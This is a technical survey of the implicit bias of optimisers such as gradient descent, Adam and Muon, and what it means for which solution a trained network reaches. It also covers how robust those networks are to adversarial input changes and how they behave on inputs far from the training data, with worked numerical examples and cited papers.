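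All three optimisers are forms of steepest descent. Each takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, and they differ in the norm that measures the step. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for squared error, steepest descent does not always find the fit that is smallest in its own norm. With one example, the slopes keep the same ratio throughout training, but with several examples the ratio can change. In the paper's experiment with two examples and three weights, steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm reached a solution that depended on the step size. Even with infinitesimal steps, it did not reach the solution with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm.

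### Linear regression: the nearest solution

Gunasekar and colleagues show that when a linear regression problem has at least one perfect fit, any gradient descent run whose loss converges to zero reaches the perfect fit closest to the starting weights in Euclidean distance. If the weights start at zero, this is the minimum-norm solution.

The proof relies on each example's gradient being a multiple of its input, so every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. The weights can therefore move only within the space that those inputs span, and they can reach exactly one perfect fit. The result holds for any step size at which the run converges, and for training on random batches. It also holds with momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one, if the weights start at zero.

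In the example above, the perfect fits are (1, 2) + c·(2, −1) for any c, and the output at (10, −5) is 25c. The direction (2, −1) is at right angles to the only training input, so gradient descent leaves c at its starting value, just as it did with w.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove a similar theorem for mirror descent, which applies its steps to a transformed version of the weights. The transformation comes from a convex function called the potential. If the run starts at the potential's minimum and converges to zero loss, it reaches the perfect fit with the lowest potential, so a developer can choose what to minimise by choosing the potential. But adding momentum to the weights themselves, instead of to their transformed values, can lead to a different perfect fit, which depends on the momentum and step sizes.

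### Very wide networks

A very wide neural network trains almost like a linear model. Each parameter has to change only slightly to fit the data, so the network's output stays close to its starting value plus a linear function of the parameter changes. *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart, 2020) uses this linear approximation to work out which solution training reaches.

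The output of a fully trained ReLU network at an input is provably approximately the sum of two terms. The first is the output of the interpolating function with the smallest norm, where the architecture determines the norm. This term is almost the same for every random start. The second term depends on the starting parameters, because gradient descent moves the parameters in at most n directions for n training examples and leaves their components in all other directions unchanged. This term is zero at the training inputs and generally nonzero elsewhere.

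When the starting biases are zero, the second term grows as σᴸ, where σ is the scale of the starting weights and L is the number of layers. Doubling σ in a three-layer network multiplies the term by 8 and its contribution to the squared error by 64. Nonnenmacher and colleagues tested this on 100 images of handwritten zeros and ones, with networks up to 4,000 neurons wide. They trained every network to an error below 0.00001. At larger values of σ, the test error rose at about the predicted rate.

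Optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter, such as AdaGrad, change the first term as well. The trained network still fits the data, but its outputs on other inputs now come from minimising a different norm. The batch size also affects the solution with these optimisers, whereas it makes almost no difference with plain gradient descent. In the experiments, AdaGrad and Adam, another adaptive optimiser, gave higher test errors than gradient descent at the same low training error.

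These theorems assume squared error, small steps and a width that grows polynomially with the number of examples. They hold with high probability for each input in a bounded region, which is weaker than a bound on the largest output over the whole region. In narrower networks, or with large early steps, the parameters move too far for a linear approximation around the starting point to hold. In these cases, Nonnenmacher and colleagues linearise around a later point in training. This shows how the rest of training depends on the parameters at that point, but not how training reached them. They also found similar effects in ResNet-20 (a 20-layer image classifier) and with cross-entropy loss, both of which fall outside their assumptions.

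Other experiments suggest that the choice of optimiser matters in practical networks. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a digit dataset, one after another. With the optimiser Shampoo, which accounts for how weights interact, the networks forgot less of the earlier versions than with AdamW or plain stochastic gradient descent. Their internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions, even when training started from identical parameters. These results are harder to interpret because the runs stopped according to their test error, so they need not have reached the same training loss.

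*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that stochastic gradient descent and a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature, reach clearly separate regions of parameter space. That separation alone does not prove that the networks compute different functions, because parameter symmetries allow networks with different parameters to compute the same function.

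### Classification: the maximum-margin direction

With logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the weights keep growing and never reach a minimum, but their direction can still converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* showed that, for almost every dataset a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. This direction gives the largest margin, which is the classifier's lowest score for the right answer on any training example when the weights are scaled to length 1.

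The starting point can still matter after a long training run, because the weights approach their limiting direction extremely slowly. Suppose the only training input is (1, 0), with a positive label, and the weights start at (0, 5). The second weight stays at 5 and the first grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps of size 1, the first weight is about 13.8, and the weights still point 20 degrees away from their limit, (1, 0). Getting within one degree would take about 10¹²⁴ steps. Throughout the run, the classifier gives the input (0, 1) a score of 5 and labels it positive, whereas the limiting direction gives it a score of zero.

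The link between optimiser and norm is more reliable for classification than for regression. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that with exponential loss, which behaves like logistic loss for large scores, steepest descent with small enough steps reaches the largest possible margin in its own norm. AdaGrad is an exception, because its limiting direction can depend on the starting point and step size.

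Results for neural networks are weaker and mostly concern homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam is biased towards a large margin when the size of the parameters is measured by the largest absolute weight. They assume a smooth homogeneous network, infinitesimal steps with a decaying learning rate, and parameters whose direction converges to one with a positive margin. The smoothness assumption excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows networks that use the square of ReLU. The result only shows that the final direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for a maximum margin. A direction whose margin is far from the maximum can also satisfy these conditions, because they are local.

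### Muon and the effect of implementation details

Muon is a recent optimiser that developers use to train large language models. The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix, and it stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. In its idealised form, Muon replaces the gradient with a matrix that has the same directions but stretches them all equally. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that idealised Muon maximises the margin in this norm for linear classifiers.

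The version of Muon that people run is approximate. It divides the gradient by its size plus a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁷, and then applies five rounds of a polynomial that roughly equalises how much the gradient matrix stretches different directions. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that this version converges to the same direction as ordinary gradient descent if its steps are small enough. As the loss falls, the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than the constant. Muon then divides by an almost fixed number, and the polynomial is almost linear near zero, so each step is nearly proportional to the gradient.

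A single positive training example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, illustrates the difference. The learned weights also form a diagonal matrix. Gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice the second, and idealised Muon makes them equal. On a new input with 1 and −1.5 on the diagonal, gradient descent's classifier gives a positive score and idealised Muon's gives a negative one. If we remove the constant but keep the five rounds, the ratio of the first weight to the second is between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither gradient descent nor idealised Muon.

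Wu and colleagues also recover the idealised behaviour by increasing the number of rounds during training. For a simpler polynomial, their formula requires 69 rounds by the millionth step. Their theorems cover only linear classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step. A real training run may also stop long before its gradients are small compared with 10⁻⁷.

The same question arises for Adam, which also has a small constant in its formula. An earlier analysis that kept the constant found a bias towards Euclidean margins. Gronich and Vardi leave it out, arguing that it is usually negligible in practice, and find a bias towards margins measured in a different norm. Which result better describes a given run depends on how small the gradients become before training stops.

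### Which bias gives the lowest average error?

The best implicit bias depends on the data. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) study procedures that choose, among the weights that fit the training data perfectly, those that minimize a convex function made up of a sum of one term per weight. They assume that the inputs and noise are normally distributed and that the numbers of parameters and examples grow together in a fixed ratio. They derive a lower bound on the average test error and, under certain conditions, construct the function that attains it.

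The simplest case has uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and true weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The bound is then

σ²/(1 − δ) + (1 − δ)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and δ is the number of examples per parameter. The first term is the cost of fitting the noise, which rises with δ. The second is the cost of having too few examples to determine the weights, which falls. With σ = 0.3, the bound is 1.0 at δ = 0.1, 0.6 at δ = 0.7 and 1.0 again at δ = 0.9. The minimum Euclidean norm attains this bound, so ordinary gradient descent from zero is the best choice here.

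It is not always the best. When only 30% of the true weights are nonzero and there is little noise, minimising the sum of absolute weights does better at some values of δ, but with more noise it does much worse. Varma and Hassibi also describe an earlier experiment on an 18-layer image classifier trained with different versions of mirror descent. The version based on the ℓ10 norm gave the best test accuracy, ahead of stochastic gradient descent, and the ℓ1 version did worse than both.

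Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, reversed the ranking of two optimisers by changing only the arrangement of irrelevant features. They compared gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of Muon without momentum. Each of the 100 training inputs combined a signal shared by its class with a "shortcut", a disturbance specific to that input that lets the classifier memorise its label. They flipped each training label with 45% probability. Both optimisers fitted all the labels, including the flipped ones, after one step.

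When the shortcuts shared one direction, like altered pixels that all lie in the same column of an image, spectral gradient descent classified new inputs almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the shortcuts were spread over many directions, gradient descent did substantially better. Braun and colleagues also prove that one step of spectral gradient descent can fit every label and predict well, while further training leads to a much worse classifier. So when training stops also affects which perfect fit a developer gets. Both papers measure only average error on inputs from the same source as the training data, not the worst output.

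### Estimating implicit bias from a training run

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the bias directly in networks too complicated to analyse. The method assumes that a run ended at the minimum of the loss plus some unknown penalty, where the slopes of the loss and the penalty must cancel. The researcher chooses a form for the penalty, such as λ times the sum of squared weights, and finds the λ that makes the slopes cancel best. In the penalised u-v-w example, the final slope of the loss with respect to u is −2λu and the slope of u² is 2u, so their ratio with the sign reversed is λ.

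The method recovered known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties of moderate strength in ReLU networks. It also reproduced the effects that theory had predicted for stopping linear regression early and for the step size of gradient descent. It was much less successful with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. A penalty on squared weights accounted for only a small part of the slopes. When Rudoler and colleagues retrained the networks with the fitted penalty instead of dropout, the networks did not recover their original test performance.

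The method also cannot detect some of the biases described above. If a run reaches exactly zero squared error, the loss has no slope to match, so the estimated penalty is zero whichever solution the run reached. Rudoler and colleagues have a second version that compares each update during training with the slope of the loss. But in the u-v-w network, both the slope and the update for w are zero at every step, so this version cannot distinguish a run that kept w = 5 from one that kept w = 0.

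### Does training favour simple functions?

Researchers often explain the good average performance of over-parametrised networks by saying that training favours simple functions. This explanation combines two claims, that training reaches functions with low complexity on some measure and that such functions predict well.

For the first claim, the proofs above cover only distance from the starting weights in linear regression, margins in linear classification and, for very wide networks with small starting weights, a norm set by the architecture. Some researchers propose that networks favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes the function), but none of the proofs covers this measure.

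Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine the second claim in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. Classical learning theory connects good predictions with the simplicity of a whole class of models. If the class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a model's training error is probably close to its error on new data from the same source. Sterkenburg et al. know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. Bounds based on a trained network's norm or margin work by placing the network in a class, and they are typically too loose to be useful for networks that fit their data exactly. Some bounds based on how far a network can be compressed do give useful numbers, but only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under a description chosen in advance, and that condition is an assumption about the problem.

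Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that a model's simplicity depends on how we describe it. The minimum-norm solution, for instance, depends on the units of the inputs. In the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, suppose we record the second coordinate in units ten times smaller. The training input becomes (1, 20), and the input (10, −5) becomes (10, −50). The model that gradient descent finds from zero now outputs about −12.3 at (10, −50), whereas before the change it output 0 at the same point.

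The function with the smallest weights can also look complicated. In the earlier degree-five polynomial, f(x) = x + c·(x + 2)(x + 1)x(x − 1)(x − 2), the straight line has c = 0, but the sum of the squared coefficients is 42c² + 8c + 1, which is lowest at c = −2/21. Gradient descent on the coefficients, started from zero, therefore converges to a curve that outputs −8.4 at x = 3, where the line gives 3. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients selects the line instead.

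Even if everyone agreed on a measure of complexity and training always minimised it, the resulting network might not be safe. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the correct output for each input x is x itself, and outputs above 10 are unsafe. By most measures, the simplest function that fits the data is f(x) = x, which outputs 1,000 at x = 1,000. A function that follows the same line but stays at 10 once it reaches 10 is safe and fits the data equally well, though it is more complex.

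## Proofs about the worst-case outputs of the network that training picks

In some simple cases, researchers have proved both which solution training reaches and how that solution behaves on inputs outside the training set. Most of these proofs concern small changes to inputs near the data, and a separate group covers inputs very far from it.

### Fragile networks that fit the data

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a classifier's answer. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) describes datasets for which training reaches a network with adversarial examples close to every training example. Another network fits the same data and keeps its answers under much larger changes.

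The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, whose outputs are summed with adjustable weights. Training uses logistic or exponential loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Each of the m training inputs has d coordinates and length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another. If q is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)). This allows about d/3 examples if the inputs are exactly perpendicular, but only √d, up to a logarithmic factor, if they are random.

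The training inputs are at most 2√d apart, so no network can keep its answers under changes much larger than √d. Some networks come within a constant factor of this limit. If the inner product of any two different training inputs is at most c·d, with c below 1, then a network with one neuron per example fits all the labels, and its answers on the training inputs stay the same under any change of length up to (1 − c)/4 · √d.

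Gradient flow reaches a much more fragile network. If each label makes up a fixed share of the data, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/m) flips the answer on every training example. The attacker takes a small multiple of the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones, then subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. This change depends only on the data, so it works against every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach, whatever the width or starting parameters.

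The proof relies on the bias towards large margins. Once gradient flow classifies every training example correctly, the parameters of a homogeneous network converge to a direction that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the maximum-margin problem. Vardi and colleagues prove that every direction that satisfies these conditions gives a fragile network, so they don't need to follow training step by step.

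A hand-built example from the paper shows why a large margin can go with fragility. Take d = 10,000 and 10,000 training inputs, where input i has 100 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Half the labels are positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one hidden neuron per input, add the neurons for positive examples and subtract those for negative ones:

| Network | What neuron i computes | Sum of squared parameters | Change needed to flip an answer |
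|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, coordinate i / 50 − 1) | 20,004 | At least 50 |
| B | max(0, coordinate i / 100) | 10,001 | 2.83 is enough |

Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 on every training input. In network A, a neuron switches on only when its coordinate exceeds 50, so a change to a training input shorter than 50 leaves one neuron on and all the others off. In network B, the other 9,999 neurons are exactly at their thresholds. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 negative coordinates of a positive example makes 5,000 neurons each subtract 0.0004 from the output, which falls from 1 to −1.

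Network B gets the same scores as A with smaller parameters, so it has the larger margin once both networks are scaled to the same parameter size. For a linear classifier, a larger margin of this kind also means the inputs lie further from the boundary between the two answers. For networks with a hidden layer, a larger margin can come with inputs that lie closer to the boundary.

Vardi and colleagues also tested datasets larger than their theorem allows. They trained networks on random inputs with d coordinates, for d between 100 and 1,000, until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. The datasets had up to d^1.5 examples, or about 32,000 when d is 1,000. In every setting, at least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the lowest, and a change much shorter than √d along a single direction could flip all of these. In a separate test with d examples, raising the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made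 almost no difference.

### How training on clusters produces fragility

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from training examples to new inputs. The data come from k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and each input is a centre plus normally distributed noise. The training set must be large enough to include examples from every cluster.

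With high probability, gradient flow then converges to a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But one fixed change to the inputs, of length at most a constant times √(d/k), flips almost all of those answers. A network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate, and flipping its answers takes a change longer than √d/8. The gap between these two lengths therefore widens as the number of clusters grows.

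The theorem requires a very large number of coordinates if the clusters are wide. For ten clusters with perpendicular centres and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the condition on overlap and noise alone requires about 51 million coordinates. If the noise is small enough that each cluster has a radius of about 1, about 3,400 coordinates are enough.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights that training produces on such data. When a hidden neuron is active, the gradient of its output with respect to its incoming weights is the input itself. If the neuron has a positive output weight, each positive example that activates it early in training therefore pulls its incoming weights towards that example with about the same strength, and negative examples push them away. Its incoming weights end up pointing along the sum of the positive cluster centres.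 For neurons with negative output weights, they end up pointing along the sum of the negative centres.

For an example of the resulting network, take d = 10,000 and k = 100, and let cluster j have its centre at 100 in coordinate j and zero elsewhere. The first 50 clusters are positive and the other 50 are negative. Up to a constant factor, the averaged network is

f(x) = max(0, sum of coordinates 1 to 50) − max(0, sum of coordinates 51 to 100)

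At the first centre, the two sums are 100 and 0, so the network correctly outputs a positive number. Subtracting 1 from each of the first 50 coordinates and adding 1 to each of the next 50 makes both sums 50 and the output zero, so any further step in this direction makes the output negative. This change has length √100 = 10, although the nearest centre with the opposite label is 141 away. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster, each switching on only above 50, still classifies every input less than 50 from a centre correctly.

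Ordinary noise almost never produces this change. Noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate has a length of about 100, ten times that of the attack. But its signs are random, so its effects on the two sums mostly cancel, and it shifts the difference between them by only about 10. Flipping the answer takes a shift of 100, which has a chance of less than 10⁻²², so even a huge test set from the same source would not reveal the problem.

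Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent with finite steps produces this averaging within a stated number of steps. They fix the output weights, start the other parameters very close to zero, and assume that the cluster centres are perpendicular and that the number of coordinates grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. Their synthetic experiment was far less extreme, with 3,072 coordinates and 10 clusters, but the neurons still averaged the centres of their own class.

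### Changing the activation function

The same data and training method can lead to a robust network if the neurons have a different activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the output of a ReLU neuron with weights w by

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

They call this a polynomial ReLU, and p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, the formula equals the ordinary ReLU output times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. A neuron therefore responds less to inputs that point away from w.

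This changes which clusters attract a neuron early in training. Each positive cluster that activates the neuron pulls it in proportion to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose two positive centres are at right angles, and a neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with them.

- With p = 1, both pull equally, and the neuron turns towards their average.
- With p = 2, the pulls have strengths 0.8 and 0.6. Their sum points along the neuron's own direction, so it does not turn.
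- With p = 3, the strengths are 0.64 and 0.36, and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

Min and Vidal calculated how large a change each type of network withstands when its neurons align in these ways. The limit is about 1/√k times the length of a centre for the averaged ReLU network, and about 0.71 times that length for a polynomial ReLU network with one direction per cluster. In the example with 100 clusters and centres of length 100, the limits are about 10 and 71. The second limit is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could withstand larger changes for both clusters.

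In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that training reaches these two solutions. They proved part of the argument about early alignment and supported the rest with experiments. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU part of the conjecture in their own setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that gradient flow on a two-layer polynomial ReLU network finds an optimally robust classifier for normally distributed clusters with perpendicular centres of equal length, even without adversarial examples in the training data.

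The robustness result depends on the activation function matching the data, and real data may not have such neat clusters. In the 2024 experiments, networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even still became more robust as p increased. But their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

### Giving the network finer labels

Li and colleagues kept the ordinary ReLU but changed each training example's label to its cluster. They trained a network with one output per cluster, then added up the predicted probabilities separately for the positive and negative clusters. Under assumptions similar to those of their averaging theorem, gradient descent gives each neuron the direction of a single cluster, and the combined classifier withstands input changes of length up to a constant times √d.

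The finer labels do not rule out fragile networks by themselves. Li and colleagues construct one in which the output for cluster j responds to that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. In the 100-cluster example, and up to a constant factor, the output for cluster 1 is

max(0, coordinate 1 + sum of coordinates 1 to 50)

At the first centre, this equals 200. The outputs for the other positive clusters are 100 and those for the negative clusters are zero, so the network identifies the cluster correctly and its training loss is nearly zero. But subtracting 2 from each positive coordinate and adding 2 to each negative one lowers the output for cluster 1 to 98 and raises the outputs for the negative clusters to 102, so a change of length 20 is enough to flip the answer. Gradient descent avoids this network, so the robustness comes from the labels and the implicit bias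 together.

Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained one version with all ten labels and another with only two. The two labels were odd and even for the digits in MNIST, and two groups of five classes for the photographs in CIFAR-10. They then tested both versions on the two-way task under a standard attack that searches for harmful changes. On both datasets, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate at every size of change where the two versions differed noticeably. An attack can miss harmful changes, so these accuracies are upper limits on the worst-case accuracy at each size of change.

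### How slowly a robust solution can arrive

Even when the limit of training is robust, a real run stops before reaching it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study the delay in a network with two neurons and two training inputs:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

In a simple example, the training data are the input −1 with a negative label and the input 1 with a positive label. The most robust classifier switches its answer at x = 0, a distance of 1 from each input. Once the trained classifier labels both inputs correctly, gradient descent with small enough steps moves it toward the most robust one, but the distance between its boundary and 0 almost always shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

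This happens because the boundary eventually lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting parameters, while the denominator grows only like ln t, so halving the boundary's distance from 0 requires roughly squaring the number of steps. For example, if the constant is 1 and the denominator is exactly ln t, the boundary is at about 0.072 after a million steps and 0.036 after a trillion.

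Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow. In the example above, though, after a million steps the network already withstands changes of up to 0.93, where the maximum possible is 1. The slow rate matters more when the starting parameters put the boundary far from the centre, or when a guarantee depends on the exact limit.

### The law of robustness

A network's Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which its output changes as the input moves. A small enough constant would rule out small harmful changes to the input, but small networks cannot always have one and also fit the training data. Bubeck and Sellke proved this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). As Frei and colleagues describe the result, a network needs many spare parameters to interpolate its training data with a small Lipschitz constant.

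Suppose there are n examples with d input coordinates, and the labels contain some random noise. A network with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise level must then have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

√(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms. A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, therefore needs about nd parameters. The theorem assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large, that the inputs have length about 1, and that they are spread over many dimensions in a way that makes every smooth function nearly constant on most of them. A suitably scaled normal distribution has this property.

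The proof works by counting functions. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, the spread of the inputs makes its values too uniform to follow random noise. Its chance of fitting all n noisy labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For at least one of them to have a good chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the formula.

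The MNIST training set has n = 60,000 images of d = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. With p = 1 million parameters, the formula gives √47, or about 6.9. With 10 million parameters it gives about 2.2, and with 47 million it gives about 1. These numbers show only the scale, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Handwritten digits also have little label noise and do not meet the assumption about the inputs.

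The law only describes which fits are possible, so it doesn't establish that larger networks will be more robust, although it is sometimes read that way. Extra parameters can make smooth fits available, but they don't remove the steep ones, such as a smooth fit with a narrow three-neuron bump added.

Training need not select the smooth solutions either. In the cluster problem of Frei and colleagues, a robust network exists at every width from k neurons upwards, but gradient flow reaches a fragile one however many neurons are added. This shows that adding parameters alone does not guarantee that the trained network is robust. It does not contradict the law, because the labels contain no noise.

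### Very distant inputs

A ReLU network's architecture determines the shape of its output far from the data. Along a ray t·v, where v is a fixed direction and t grows from zero, the input to each first-layer neuron is t(w·v) + b. This is a straight line in t, so it changes sign at most once. After any sign change, the neuron's output either stays at zero or equals this input.

Once every neuron in the first layer has stopped changing sign, the input to each neuron in the second layer is also a straight-line function of t, so each of them changes sign at most once more. The same argument applies to every later layer. A network has finitely many neurons, so beyond some distance its output is exactly αt + β, where α and β depend on the direction.

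For example, this network matches x² exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

Past x = 2, the network follows a straight line with slope 5. At x = 10 it outputs 44 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it outputs 494 instead of 10,000.

This behaviour can be correct when the target is linear. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Xu and colleagues about very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent in the nearly linear regime. These networks fail to extrapolate most curved targets, but they learn linear ones if the training data are diverse enough. The architectural argument needs no such assumption about training. Every ReLU network in the minimum-loss set becomes linear along each ray, and training determines only the slopes.

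A classifier's confidence can therefore approach 100% far from any data. With two classes, suppose the first class's score exceeds the second's by αt + β. The probability of the first class is then 1/(1 + e^(−(αt+β))). If α = 0.1 and β = 0, it is 73% at t = 10, 99.3% at t = 50 and 99.995% at t = 100. No training example needs to lie near this ray. Rocha and colleagues credit Hein and colleagues with showing that ReLU networks produce arbitrarily high confidence in this way. With more than two classes, confidence approaches 100% along a ray whenever one class's score has a larger slope than all the others.

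If the network outputs a number instead of a probability, its output grows without limit whenever α is not zero. Over a finite box, the output has a largest value, but that value generally grows with the box.

Networks with bounded activation functions level off instead. The output of a tanh neuron lies between −1 and 1 and approaches a constant along every ray. If all the hidden neurons are tanh neurons, the later layers receive nearly constant inputs far along a ray, so the network's output approaches a constant too. The output differs from the final bias by at most the sum of the absolute values of the last layer's weights. If the last layer has 1,000 weights of size 0.1 or less, that difference is at most 100 for any input.

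This bound holds in the worst case, but it depends on the trained weights and can be very loose. The constant can also vary by direction, and a classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Dividing each input by its length before passing it to the network has a similar effect, because all points on a ray from the origin then give the same output. A ReLU network without this step also levels off in directions where its outermost slopes happen to cancel, as in the three-neuron bump, but in general they need not cancel in every direction.

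Rocha and colleagues measured a trained GELU network and found that its output diverged for both large positive and large negative inputs. A single neuron's behaviour can therefore be misleading, because GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows like a straight line for large positive inputs but approaches zero for large negative ones. Neurons with positive incoming weights are active when the network's input is large and positive, and neurons with negative incoming weights are active when it is large and negative, so a network that contains both kinds can grow in both directions.

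A formula by Domingos, which Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend to random batches and to optimisers such as Adam, connects these distant outputs to the training examples. Under gradient flow, the output at any input x changes at the rate

−(1/n) · Σ K(x, xᵢ) · ℓ′ᵢ

Here ℓ′ᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. K(x, xᵢ) measures how similarly the outputs at x and xᵢ respond to changes in the parameters. It is the inner product of the two outputs' lists of slopes, with one slope per parameter in each list.

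For an active ReLU neuron in the first layer, the slopes with respect to the incoming weights are proportional to x. The similarity K can therefore grow in proportion to the distance, so one training example can have a very large effect on a distant output. For a tanh neuron, these slopes shrink to zero once the neuron levels off. If K is zero for every training example throughout the run, the output at x keeps its starting value, as happened with the u-v-w network at the input (0, 1).

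### From two layers to deep networks

The argument about rays holds for ReLU networks of any depth, but the fragility proofs cover only two-layer networks. Vardi and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open question. The first part of their proof carries over, because gradient flow also converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker direction in deep homogeneous ReLU networks. The next part doesn't carry over, because it relies on each hidden neuron's weights being a combination of the training inputs, which are nearly perpendicular. In a deep network, the weights of later layers combine the outputs of earlier layers, and those outputs may be far from perpendicular even when the inputs are nearly perpendicular.

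Many practical networks are not homogeneous either. In a deep network with a bias in every layer, doubling all the parameters multiplies some contributions to the output by higher powers of 2 than others. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged, have the same effect. ResNet18 has skip connections, so the two-layer theorems do not apply to it.

Experiments by Li and colleagues give some evidence about the mechanism in deep networks. They took a ResNet18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, kept most of it fixed, and replaced its final layer with a small two-layer network. When they trained the small network on two labels, each covering a group of classes, its neurons averaged the features of the classes in each group. With ten labels, the neurons separated the classes. Averaging therefore occurs in features that a deep network has learned, but these experiments do not show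 whether it also occurs inside a deep network when all its layers train together.

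## Measuring how common good and bad solutions are in the set

The proofs above attribute a trained network's behaviour to implicit bias. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposes another explanation, called the volume hypothesis. It holds that most parameter settings that fit the training data also predict well on new data, so almost any method of finding a fit would find a good network. If good settings are rare, gradient descent must be selecting them.

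Most of these studies use classifiers and count a network as fitting the data if it labels every training example correctly. A small change to the parameters usually leaves all the labels correct, so the set of networks that fit has a positive volume, unlike the exact solutions for squared error, which form thin surfaces. The share of good networks is the chance that a randomly drawn network does well on new data, given that it fits the training data. This share depends on the distribution of the draws, which is usually uniform or normal, like the distributions used to set the starting weights for training.

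Bad settings exist. In slides for a talk on their work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues mention a network with over 10,000 parameters that can fit its few training images perfectly and get 10,000 test images wrong. Researchers disagree about how much of the volume such settings fill.

### Guess and check

The simplest test is to draw random parameters, check whether the network labels every training example correctly, and repeat until it does. This method, called guess and check, uses no gradients, so gradient descent cannot explain any success it has on new data.

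Chiang and colleagues used guess-and-check on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. The networks it found were about as accurate on test images as those trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). However, this comparison covered only networks with similar training losses, measured after scaling the weights to a standard size. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most guess-and-check networks have higher losses.

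*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced much of the similarity between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. Peleg and Hein used each method to fit 2,000 networks to 16 images of zeros and sevens. With weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard, smaller scale for the starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%.

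Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the labels are right, the loss is already close to zero and the gradients are tiny. SGD then practically stops, while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because in these ReLU networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies every output by that number and leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

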